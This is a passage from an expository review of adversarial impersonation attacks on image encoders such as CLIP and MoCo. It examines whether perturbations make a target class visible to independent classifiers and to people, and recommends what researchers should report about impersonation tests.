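| Attacked photograph | 77% | 0% | 0% |
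| Picture generated from the unaltered photograph's embedding | 42% | 0% | 2% |
| Picture generated from the attacked photograph's embedding | 0% | 64% | 92% |

The classifier never recognised the target in the attacked photographs, but it did in most of the pictures BindDiffusion generated from their embeddings. BindDiffusion receives only the embedding, which the attack had already matched to the target. A convincing picture of a dog is therefore evidence that the attack fooled a downstream program, but not that anything in the attacked photograph looks like a dog.

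An attack that fools one downstream program may not fool another. Zhang and colleagues also ran an attack without gradients and stopped it once ImageBind gave the wrong label. It succeeded 98% of the time with an average similarity of only 0.26, but the generated pictures almost never showed the target. When they continued the attack until the similarity reached 0.37, 38% of the generated pictures received the target label.

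### Five levels of evidence

To keep such results apart, Yang and Zhou divide the evidence for an attack's effect into five levels.

| Level | Subject | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Intended target | A list linking the target to a known class | Whether the image changed at all |
| 1 | Match in the attacked encoder | Similarity to the target's embedding | Whether any other model recognises the target |
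| 2 | Recognition by an independent model | A separate classifier that has passed control tests | Whether people recognise the target |
| 3 | Effect on downstream programs | Captions, answers to questions or search results | Whether people recognise the target |
| 4 | Recognition by people | An experiment with viewers, planned in advance | Whether the image means the same to everyone |

Success at one level doesn't imply success at the level before or after it. The attacked photographs in *Adversarial Illusions* succeeded at levels 1 and 3 but failed at level 2.

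Petrov and Kwiatkowska's remaining distance belongs at level 1. Their impersonation rate fits best at level 3, because the linear probe is a downstream program. Only their own inspection of the pictures, which was not an experiment, is relevant to level 4.

### A judge with controls

Yang and Zhou's test for level 2 mainly uses a ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 labelled classes. The encoders they attacked are transformers that were originally trained on pictures paired with text, so the classifier differs from them in both architecture and original training.

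If a judge finds no target, the target may be absent or the judge may be poor at detecting it. Yang and Zhou therefore tested the judge on pictures that contained the target. Some were ordinary photographs of the target class. Others were source images blended with a real target photograph, which made up 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the blend. The judge's score rose with each increase in the target photograph's share.

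To check whether the judge responds to any disturbance, they also measured its scores on each attacked image for 16 randomly chosen classes other than the source and the target. These "shuffled targets" show how much the attack raises the scores of classes it was not aimed at.

The calculation starts from the judge's raw score z for each class. The margin of class a in picture x is

m_a(x) = z_a − log(average of exp(z_c) over all other classes c).

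Apart from a constant, this is the logarithm of the odds that the judge gives to class a. The score for an attacked image x′ is the rise in the target's margin, minus the average rise for the shuffled targets:

S = [m_a(x′) − m_a(x)] − average over shuffled targets b of [m_b(x′) − m_b(x)].

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a judge knows only five classes, and an attack tries to turn a cat into a dog.

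| Class | Raw score before | Raw score after | Margin before | Margin after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (source) | 9 | 7 | | | |
| Dog (target) | 3 | 6 | −4.6 | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| Frog | 1 | 1 | −6.6 | −4.9 | 1.7 |
| Lorry | 0 | 0 | −7.6 | −5.9 | 1.7 |
| Teapot | 0 | 0 | −7.6 | −5.9 | 1.7 |

The margins for frog, lorry and teapot rise by 1.7 although their raw scores stay the same, because the cat's raw score has fallen, which raises the odds of every other label. Subtracting this general rise gives S = 5.0 − 1.7 = 3.3. This score is clearly positive, but the judge still ranks "cat" above "dog". The score measures how much evidence for the target the attack has added, not whether the target has become the judge's answer.

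For comparison, Yang and Zhou used the average score of the 50% blends, 5.37, which they fixed before the main experiment. Two other sets of blends gave 5.71 and 4.65, so this reference level is uncertain by roughly 15%. It does not mark the point at which an attack becomes dangerous or a person starts to see the target.

A 50% blend is also a large change. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) put the typical Euclidean distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130, so blending them equally changes each by about 65. The largest budget in Yang and Zhou's experiment, 64/255, permits a perturbation of length up to 97. An attack with that budget can change a picture by as much in total as a typical 50% blend, although it can't change any single pixel value by as much as a blend can.

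### How much of the target the judge found

For each encoder and budget, Yang and Zhou attacked 300 pairs, each consisting of a photograph from a 100-class subset of ImageNet and a target class. Each attack ran for 20 steps, moving the photograph's embedding towards that of a sentence for the target class and away from that of the sentence for its original class.

The table gives the average score at each budget. For the largest budget, the last two columns give the share of images with the target among the judge's top five classes, and the similarity to the target sentence in the attacked encoder. PMG and TRADES are two other adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and SigLIP is an ordinary encoder trained on images and text with a different loss. The last three rows come from a follow-up experiment on a slightly different selection of photographs.

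| Encoder | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | Target in top five | Similarity in attacked encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 1.3% | 0.49 |
| CLIP with FARE | 0.31 | 2.44 | 3.40 | 19.0% | 0.38 |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 0.29 | 3.16 | 5.24 | 29.3% | 0.32 |
| CLIP with PMG | 0.39 | 3.07 | 4.90 | 26.3% | 0.32 |
| CLIP with TRADES | 0.37 | 2.87 | 4.30 | 21.3% | 0.32 |
| SigLIP | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.3% | 0.28 |

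Yang and Zhou give FARE's top-five rate as 18.0% in their summary, which is the figure from the follow-up.

At a budget of 4/255, the scores were close to zero for every encoder. At the two larger budgets, attacks on the fine-tuned encoders added much more evidence of the target than attacks on ordinary CLIP. Yang and Zhou had specified eight such comparisons in advance, and attacks on the fine-tuned encoder scored higher in all of them, by 1.8 to 4.5 points.

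The score is a difference between log odds, so it can be converted into a ratio of odds. At 64/255, the typical attack multiplied the target's odds, relative to the shuffled targets, by about 2 for ordinary CLIP, 30 for FARE and 190 for TeCoA. Even a factor of 190 may not change the judge's answer, because an unrelated class starts with very low odds. If the judge initially gives the target a probability of 1 in 10,000, multiplying its odds by 190 still leaves the probability below 2%.

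None of the averages reached the reference level of 5.37. TeCoA came within 3% of it, and both TeCoA and PMG passed the lower estimate of 4.65. Yang and Zhou leave these cases undecided, which seems right given the uncertainty in the reference level. The top-five rates also support leaving them undecided. A 50% blend raised the share of pictures with the target in the top five by 32.4 percentage points, not much more than the 29.3% for attacks on TeCoA.

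The scores also varied widely between images. For TeCoA at 64/255, the standard deviation was 4.4, almost as large as the average. Many images probably contained more evidence of the target than a typical 50% blend, while others contained almost none.

The results at 16/255 are more relevant to the altered cats and dogs, because that budget is slightly larger than the smaller of the two that Petrov and Kwiatkowska used. At 16/255, the target was in the judge's top five for 8.0% of the attacks on FARE and 12.3% of those on TeCoA, compared with 1.0% for ordinary CLIP. If attacks on MoCo v2 give similar results, this kind of judge would not recognise a dog in most of the altered cats.

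A transformer classifier used as a second judge ranked the encoders in the same order at the two larger budgets. For the fine-tuned encoders, the two judges' scores for individual images had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.59. The difference between ordinary and fine-tuned encoders therefore doesn't depend on which judge is used, but the result for a single image might depend on it.

### When similarity is informative

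After the largest attacks, similarity to the target was highest in ordinary CLIP, even though the judge found very little of the target in those images. Among ordinary CLIP, FARE and TeCoA, the encoders with higher average similarity had lower average scores from the judge. Yang and Zhou predicted that this reversed ranking would hold across all six encoders, but it did not. SigLIP had the lowest similarity and the lowest judge's score, and the rank correlation across all six was 0.03. Comparing similarity scores from different encoders therefore does not show which attack made the target more recognisable.

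Similarity is a more useful predictor within a single fine-tuned encoder. Images that gained more similarity to the target also tended to gain more evidence of it, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.51. For ordinary CLIP, the correlations were between −0.04 and 0, and there was little to predict because nearly all the judge's scores were low.

Even within the fine-tuned encoders, similarity is too weakly related to the judge's results to replace the judge. Yang and Zhou fitted a simple model that used only the encoder and budget to predict whether the target would enter the judge's top five. Given one image where it did and one where it didn't, the model ranked them correctly 82.9% of the time. Adding each image's gain in similarity raised this only to 83.9%.

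Running the PGD attack for 100 steps instead of 20 raised the similarity measured by the attacked encoder, but usually didn't make the target easier for the judge to recognise. At 64/255, the extra steps lowered the judge's score for ordinary CLIP from 0.75 to 0.61 and for TeCoA from 5.02 to 4.59, as they had for FARE. They raised the score in only one of six comparisons, for TeCoA at 16/255.

### What the test leaves open

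This experiment differs from an impersonation attack mainly in the kind of target. Yang and Zhou used sentences as targets, which describe a class but not a particular dog, its pose or its background. An attack with an image as its target could reproduce that image's background and still score poorly with a judge that checks only for dogs. Yang and Zhou's attack also pushed the image away from its original class, which an impersonation attack does only indirectly.

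The instrument could be adapted to image targets. The positive controls would be blends with the photograph whose embedding the attack matches, and the shuffled targets would include other photographs of dogs as well as unrelated pictures. A judge with fixed class labels cannot tell two poodles apart, so an independent encoder would have to replace it and rank the photographs by similarity to the attacked image. The image would show something of the individual dog if the intended dog came first, but only the class if all the dogs moved up equally.

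The comparison also doesn't prove that adversarial fine-tuning caused the higher scores, because these finished encoders differ in other ways and FARE's training budget is uncertain. A causal effect is likely, since the results agree across four fine-tuning methods, although all the photographs came from one dataset.

Finally, both judges were neural networks, so the experiment provides no evidence at level 4.

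### Small perturbations can sway people

Experiments with ordinary classifiers show that a perturbation can influence people without their recognising its target. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered pictures to fool ten ImageNet classifiers at once. To each classifier they added a layer that imitates how human vision blurs away from the centre of gaze. The targets were class labels, and the perturbation budget was 32/255, slightly above the larger of the two budgets used for the altered cats and dogs.

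Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flickering patterns that cut short further processing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, some pictures carried the same perturbation turned upside down, which kept its size and texture but meant it no longer matched the picture. The upright perturbations fooled two networks that were not used in the attack between 57% and 89% of the time, while the inverted ones changed those networks' answers at most 1.5% of the time.

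People made more mistakes with the upright perturbations. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The average difference was about two-thirds of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.66).

If people mislabel a picture of a cat more often after an attack, the perturbation may only have hidden parts of the cat. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included pictures for which both available answers were wrong. For example, people had to label an aeroplane altered towards "dog" as either "cat" or "dog". They picked the target class more often than chance, so the perturbation pushed their answers towards that class. People with unlimited time generally still saw the original object.

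Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used smaller budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255. In one experiment, they showed 389 people two versions of the same photograph, each altered towards a different class. For example, an omelette might be altered towards "cat" in one version and "truck" in the other. The researchers sometimes asked which version looked more like a cat, and sometimes which looked more like a truck. Across all budgets, people chose the version altered towards the class in the question 55% to 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

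At 2/255, people chose the image altered toward the target 52% of the time, with an effect size of 0.18. A neural network not used in the attack chose it 85.3% of the time. An independent network can therefore detect a target in images where people barely respond to it. When people classified single altered pictures, they made few mistakes even at 16/255. The perturbation had influenced their choice between two nearly identical omelettes without making either one look like a cat.

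These attacks may have been easier for people to detect than a standard impersonation attack, because they targeted six networks at once and had to work after random rotations, shifts and changes of scale. In a separate experiment, people who were asked which perturbation looked more like the target chose those computed on transformers more often than those computed on convolutional networks (d = 0.91). The transformer perturbations also contained more edges. This is further evidence that the transformer architecture does not explain why MoCo v3's perturbations are less meaningful.

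### When people recognise the target

Adversarial training produces a much larger effect. Gaziv and colleagues showed 119 people altered pictures for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose from nine kinds of animal. They computed the changes using ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the classifier ResNet-50. The largest change in the main comparison had a Euclidean length of 30. Spread evenly across the image, this would be a change of about 0.08 per pixel value, which is between the two budgets used for the altered cats and dogs.

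With an ordinary network, the perturbations did not make people choose the target animal more often. With a network trained on perturbations of length 3, people chose the target about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target, with the same limit on the perturbation's length, had no effect.

Another of their experiments was closer to impersonation because it matched the image's embedding to the average embedding of 60 photographs from a new class of animal, rather than raising the score of a known class. People still tended to choose the intended animal, though less often than in the main experiment. Because the target was an average rather than one photograph, the result doesn't show whether people could recognise an individual animal.

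Networks trained more strongly, at lengths of 3 and 10, worked well on people, but one trained at a length of 1 was far less effective. Springer and colleagues found that matched embeddings carried over best to ordinary networks at training lengths of 0.1 and 1. The encoder whose attacks carry over best to other networks may therefore not be the one whose attacks most convince people. Gaziv and colleagues also found weaker effects with networks trained under a limit on each pixel value, as FARE and TeCoA are, so the 60% they reported should not be taken as an estimate for those encoders.

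In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested ordinary MoCo v2. They started from random noise and changed it, with no limit on the size of the change, until its activations at one stage of a network matched those of a photograph. About 20 people per experiment then assigned each resulting image to one of 16 categories. They did little better than guessing on images matched at the last stages of MoCo v2 and other ordinary networks. As with Engstrom and colleagues' ordinary classifier, removing the limit did not make the target recognisable.

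Pictures matched to adversarially trained classifiers were easier to recognise, but still harder to recognise than real photographs. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, however, those more resistant to attack did not reliably have more recognisable pictures (the correlation was 0.31, which could be due to chance).

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's pictures to the other networks and averaged the results for each of 219 network stages. The stages whose pictures other networks recognised were largely the ones whose pictures people recognised. This supports using independent networks to rank encoders, as Yang and Zhou did, but it doesn't validate a network's result for a single image. The size of an effect can also differ greatly between people and networks, as it did in the omelette experiment (52%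 and 85.3%).

### Choosing is not the same as recognising

In all these experiments, people picked from a list, which makes weak effects measurable but also allows educated guesses. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often anticipate the labels machines gave to adversarial images, including some that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) disputes how much this reveals about perception. It found that agreement between people and machines was weak, varied widely between people and images, and depended on which answers people could choose from. People seemed to use superficial clues such as colour, and agreement fell to near chance once the experiments controlled for these.

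The altered cats and dogs would be especially open to this problem. A viewer who must answer "cat" or "dog" and notices something odd about a cat may say "dog" because it is the only alternative. A better test would first ask viewers to name what they see, without mentioning dogs. It would then ask them to pick the target from ten photographs of similar dogs, where guessing succeeds 10% of the time. Viewers would not know which encoder each image came from, and some images would carry inverted perturbations. If viewers named a dog but could not pick out the right one, the attack would have added general dog features without reproducing the target dog.

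## What a meaningful perturbation implies about robustness

If an attack makes a program label a cat picture "dog", and viewers can see some dog in the picture, the program's mistake is smaller than the impersonation rate implies. How much smaller depends on what people still see in the picture, which researchers running impersonation tests usually assume rather than check.

### The assumption behind the score

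Let H(x) be the label that people give to a picture x, and g(x) the label from a program built on the encoder. An impersonation test counts an altered cat picture as an error if the program calls it a dog, and so no longer agrees with the original label:

g(x + δ) ≠ H(x).

But the program's job is to describe the picture it receives, so it is mistaken only if

g(x + δ) ≠ H(x + δ).

The two conditions are equivalent as long as H(x + δ) = H(x), meaning people give the altered picture the same label as the original. If people label it differently, the test can count a correct answer as a failure.

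Petrov and Kwiatkowska assume this when they require altered pictures to be "semantically indistinguishable" from the originals. Their overlap and breakaway risks rely on a stronger requirement, which they call the self-similarity assumption. Under this assumption, a picture should be more similar to its own altered version than to any other picture, however similar, because the altered version is by definition visually indistinguishable from the original.

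A perturbation can meet the weaker requirement, that the picture keep its meaning, and fail the stronger one, that it look the same. For example, a viewer may notice grain all over a picture but still see only a cat. Unchanged meaning is enough to justify a score based on labels. Scores based on distance are harder to defend, because an encoder should perhaps record grain or a change of colour.

A small ε does not guarantee either requirement. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, using a change of Euclidean length 19. A random perturbation of the same length was imperceptible. They also proved that finding a distance that always agrees with people about which changes matter is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because with such a distance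 one could label any picture correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

### What people notice at these budgets

Studies disagree about how visible changes are at budgets similar to or smaller than Petrov and Kwiatkowska's, which were about 13 and 26 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers identified most pictures altered by 4 levels or more, and over 80% of those altered by 8 levels. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* tested an attack that matched embeddings, and people told to look for changes flagged only 27.4% of altered pictures at 8 levels and 42% at 16.

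The kind of attack probably explains part of this difference. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) surveyed 127 people about pictures from several attacks, all with a budget of 0.05. Some attacks were more visible than others, and the ratings for one, SimBA-DCT, were very similar to those for unaltered pictures. Attacks with this budget can therefore make visible changes, but they don't always.

What people see in the changed picture depends even more on the network under attack. Gaziv and colleagues also made untargeted changes, again of Euclidean length 30. People almost always still named the original animal when the changes were computed on an ordinary classifier, but about 90% of answers no longer matched it when the classifier was adversarially trained. The results varied little across viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds.

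So at the same perturbation length, the assumption can hold for an ordinary network and fail for an adversarially trained one. Petrov and Kwiatkowska compared the two at equal budgets, which doesn't ensure that the altered pictures preserve the source equally well. Gaziv and colleagues' result can't be applied directly to fine-tuned MoCo v2, because they attacked classifiers and limited the total length of the change instead of the change to each pixel value. However, they found by inspection that a per-pixel limit produced comparable effects.

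Petrov and Kwiatkowska's own pictures also put their assumption in doubt, since they report "semantically meaningful distortions" in the attacks on fine-tuned MoCo v2.

### Checking whether the original label still fits

Researchers can test the assumption by asking people to label the altered pictures. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test on the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier at the time. AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255, fooled the classifier on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then classified the altered versions of those pictures.

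A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. Bartoldson and colleagues call 39% of the invalid pictures "deceptive", because the classifier and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. These roughly 280 pictures make up 11% of the classifier's apparent errors. The other invalid pictures were "ambiguous" and did not clearly show any object.

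Removing the invalid pictures raised the classifier's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimated accuracy of people from 90.5% to 96.5%. Both estimates for people assume that they would correctly label every picture the classifier got right, which the study did not check. The study also had only three human raters, all from the team. The count of 727 is therefore rough, but it is large enough to show that the original labels can understate a robust network's performance.

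*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) treated changes of 8/255 to CIFAR-10 pictures as imperceptible. In its examples, attacks on adversarially trained networks made pictures look partly like another class at 16/255, and often changed the label a person would give at 32/255. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, since the 727 invalid pictures are only 7% of the test set. Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier was also much more robust than the 2022 paper's comparison networks, which had about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Attacks that succeed against a more robust network probably have to change the visible object more often.

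CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, so these percentages may not apply to full-sized photographs of cats and dogs, or to Petrov and Kwiatkowska's larger budgets.

### Three attacks with the same success rate

Three hypothetical attacks, each on 1,000 cat pictures, show how much the assumption matters. In each, the program labels 700 of the altered pictures "dog" and 300 "cat", so the impersonation rate is 70%.

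| What people see in all 1,000 pictures | Program's mistakes | Mistake rate |
|---|---|---|
| A cat, with no visible change | The 700 labelled "dog" | 70% |
| A cat, with a hint of a dog | The 700 labelled "dog" | 70% |
| A dog | The 300 labelled "cat" | 30% |

When the noise is invisible, a security engineer can accept the 70% figure without discounting it, because the attacker keeps a fully usable picture of a cat that no one has a reason to inspect. This is also the clearest case of the encoder failing to match human perception, since the embedding changes greatly while the visible content stays the same.

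If a perturbation looks faintly like a dog, that changes little for an engineer whose system has no person checking the images. When an attacker wants to get a banned image past a filter, for example, adding a trace of something harmless doesn't make the attack less useful if the banned content is still plain to see. For someone comparing the encoder with people, however, the error becomes a matter of degree, because the embedding should move somewhat towards the dog, though perhaps not as far as it did.

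Blended photographs could help measure that degree. A researcher would mix the cat photograph with the target dog photograph until viewers saw as much dog in the blend as in the attacked picture. If the encoder placed the attacked picture much closer to the target than it placed the blend, the difference would be hard to justify by what people see.

If people see the altered picture as a dog, the attacker may have defeated their own purpose. Turning a banned image into a harmless one leaves no banned content to get past the filter. When the aim is to be accepted as the target, the attack may still work, but the attacker already had a photograph of the target and could have submitted that instead, which a more robust encoder would not prevent.

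Judged by what people see, the program is now right 70% of the time, and its mistakes are the 300 pictures that the test counts as successful defences. The encoder could still be wrong about details that matter to other programs. If the altered picture shows a generic dog but has almost exactly the embedding of one particular poodle, a program that identifies individual animals would be mistaken. A face-matching program would likewise be mistaken if the altered picture looked like some other person, but not the one whose embedding it nearly matches.

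A real test will usually contain a mixture. Suppose people see a dog in 200 of the 700 pictures the program labels "dog" and in 50 of the 300 it labels "cat". The program is then wrong about 500 + 50 = 550 of the 1,000 pictures, so the mistake rate is 55%, although the impersonation rate is still 70%.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska's pictures for fine-tuned MoCo v2 probably include both noise and hints of the target, and perhaps people would read a few of the pictures as the target. Yang and Zhou's independent judge seldom recognised the target after similar attacks on fine-tuned CLIP.

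The comparison between models would change if people saw a dog in even a small share of the successfully attacked images. After 50 steps, the impersonation rate was 76.4% for the original MoCo v2 and 71.8% for the version fine-tuned on untargeted attacks. If people saw a dog in a tenth of the successful attacks on the fine-tuned version and in none of those on the original, the fine-tuned version's rate of real mistakes would be 64.6%. The benefit of fine-tuning would then be about 12 points instead of 5. No one has measured the actual share, so this calculation is only an illustration.

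The same argument can't excuse the fine-tuned versions of MoCo v3, because fine-tuning did not make the perturbations against them look more semantic.

### Would a human auditor catch the attack?

Petrov and Kwiatkowska suggested, without testing it, that a human auditor could detect the attacks on fine-tuned MoCo v2. An auditor can only help where someone looks at the pictures, and many programs use encoders because there are too many pictures for people to inspect.

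Even good auditors would raise mostly false alarms if attacks were rare. Suppose a service receives a million pictures a day, of which 100 are attacked, and its auditors flag 80% of the attacked pictures and 5% of the others. They would catch 80 attacks and raise about 50,000 false alarms. Auditors are more useful when a system has already narrowed down the pictures, for instance by sending them only disputed identity checks.

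Whether a more meaningful perturbation makes an attack harder to catch also depends on what the auditor is looking for. An auditor who looks for tampering may find a strange patch of fur more suspicious than faint noise. An auditor who checks whether the label fits the picture would easily catch an attack that leaves a plain cat labelled "dog", but would approve one that turned the cat into a convincing dog.

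Changes that follow a picture's content can still be noticeable. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six attacks that set no limit on how much each pixel value could change. Three recoloured photographs and three altered them with diffusion models. Each of 346 people rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs on a scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". None of the six attacks produced pictures that passed as real overall.

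These people had seen examples of edited pictures beforehand and knew to look for changes, so a busy auditor might do worse. Average ratings also don't show how many pictures an auditor would catch. But the result is a reason to doubt that natural-looking changes generally escape notice.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* compared four attacks at the same perturbation budget of 16/255. Ten participants had to choose the 20 of 40 pictures that they thought were perturbed. They believed the other half were unaltered, but all 40 came from attacks. They selected 84% of the pictures from AnyAttack, but only about 30% of those from either version of M-Attack. Because of this setup, the percentages can be used to rank the attacks by how noticeable they were, but not as detection rates.

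A fair test of Petrov and Kwiatkowska's claim would use the same photographs to attack both the original and the fine-tuned MoCo v2, and would include unaltered pictures to measure false alarms.

### Encoders that ignore real changes

An encoder can react to changes people consider unimportant, which has been the concern so far, but it can also fail to react to changes that matter. Tramèr and colleagues call the first error excessive sensitivity and the second excessive invariance. In the notation above, a program is too sensitive if its label g changes while people's label H stays the same, and too invariant if H changes while g stays the same.

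An ordinary robustness test rewards excessive invariance. If an attack changed an image of a cat into one that people clearly saw as a dog, a program that still answered "cat" would count as robust.

Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the problem on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each digit, an automated method found a similar training digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the original towards it within a set limit on the size of the change. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. With a limit of 0.4, at least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatically altered digits and 88% of those altered by hand.

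They then tried a classifier with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of the test digits, no change within a budget of 0.4 could make it give a label other than the original. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it covered changes that turned one digit into another.

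Other robust classifiers had the same weakness. Tramèr and colleagues tested networks on digits that people had relabelled after automatic alterations within a budget of 0.3. An ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. Networks with stronger adversarial training missed more real changes.

They attribute this to narrow training data. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 and is hard for an attacker to change much, but it is not what makes a digit an 8. A classifier can rely on such features and still do well on MNIST's neat digits. Training on shifted and rotated digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

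This is a warning about large budgets, but it doesn't show that fine-tuned encoders are too invariant. The digits are simple and nearly black and white, and the budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are at least three times the larger budget Petrov and Kwiatkowska used. Tramèr and colleagues also note that their result is about a network's final answer and implies nothing about its embeddings. Engstrom and colleagues found the opposite for embeddings. With an adversarially trained network, it was hard to give two visibly different pictures the same embedding.

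An impersonation attack that uses invisible noise reveals both errors. The encoder is too sensitive, because an invisible change moves the cat's embedding a long way, and too invariant, because a cat and a dog end up with nearly the same embedding. Fine-tuning that prevents this match can reduce both errors, as long as the perturbations allowed in training are too small for an attack to draw the target.

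Beyond that point, the training objective becomes a problem. In an example from Addepalli and colleagues, an attack at 16/255 makes a frog look partly like a deer, but standard adversarial training still trains the model to label it "frog". When they raised the perturbation budget in training from 8/255 to 16/255, a standard method's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 81.1% to 64.9%.

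Their alternative relaxes this requirement near the largest budget. In alternate training steps, the attack has to keep the altered picture perceptually similar to the original, and the classifier is trained to give both the same output. In the remaining steps, the attack can make the picture look like another class. The classifier is then trained to match a mixture of its outputs for the original and for a version with an equal or larger perturbation, so the altered frog can count as partly a deer. The method outperformed earlier defences at 8/255 and 16/255. A similar mixture of embeddings could replace the fixed target in FARE, but Addepalli and colleagues tested only classifiers.

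They also changed the test at 16/255, using attacks that don't follow gradients, because gradient attacks on robust networks tend to make the picture look like another class. One network kept 15.8% accuracy under a gradient attack and 26.5% under Square Attack. Part of that difference may come from the gradient attack changing what the pictures show, and part from Square Attack being a weaker search, so avoiding gradients cannot replace asking people what they see.

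In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made large, visible changes to pictures while keeping a classifier's original answer. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy against the original labels stayed at 100%, while an independent recogniser's fell to about 49%. In a pilot, five people also did worse than the classifier. Detectors based on the classifier's confidence caught none of the altered pictures. An encoder's stable answer, even a confident one, is therefore weak evidence that the picture still shows the same thing.

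### What to report about an impersonation test

Most of these ambiguities would disappear if researchers reported a few more details.

| What to state | What it allows a reader to check |
|---|---|
| The perturbation budget, and the budget used in fine-tuning | Whether the attack went beyond what the encoder was trained to resist |
| The number of steps, the step size and the starting point | Whether the attack could use its whole budget |
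| The result of a longer or different attack | Whether a weak search made the encoder look robust |
| The impersonation rate on a downstream program, separately for each direction | Whether the change in the embedding affected a real decision |
| How often an independent model recognises the target | Whether the target is detectable outside the attacked encoder |
| How often people name the source, the target or neither | Whether the original label still fits |
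| How often people flag attacked and unaltered pictures | Whether an auditor could help |

Several of these items match recommendations by Yang and Zhou. They ask researchers to claim similarity only for the encoder they tested, to check the independent judge with blends and shuffled targets, and to compare the attack with standard stronger ones. They also suggest testing a robust encoder at its training budget and just beyond it, where its protection may weaken before the budget is large enough for the attack to change what the picture shows.

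Automatic measures of distortion can supplement human judgments but can't replace them. In *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, average structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures, fell from 0.85 at 8/255 to 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. The paper does not call any of these changes imperceptible, because a good score does not show that people fail to notice them.

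Researchers who claim that a change is imperceptible need a suitable statistical test, because failing to find a difference between the ratings of real and altered pictures may only mean that too few people took part. Fazlija and colleagues use an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the average ratings differ by no more than 0.2 on a scale from −2 to 2. Their simulations suggest that about 50 participants give reliable averages.

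Researchers should publish the program's label and people's answers for each picture, as well as the averages, because the averages alone don't show how often the two disagree. Suppose a program labels 70% of the altered cat pictures "dog" and people see a dog in 30% of them. Judged against people's answers, the program's mistake rate is 40% if it labeled all of that 30% "dog", and 100% if it labeled none of them "dog".
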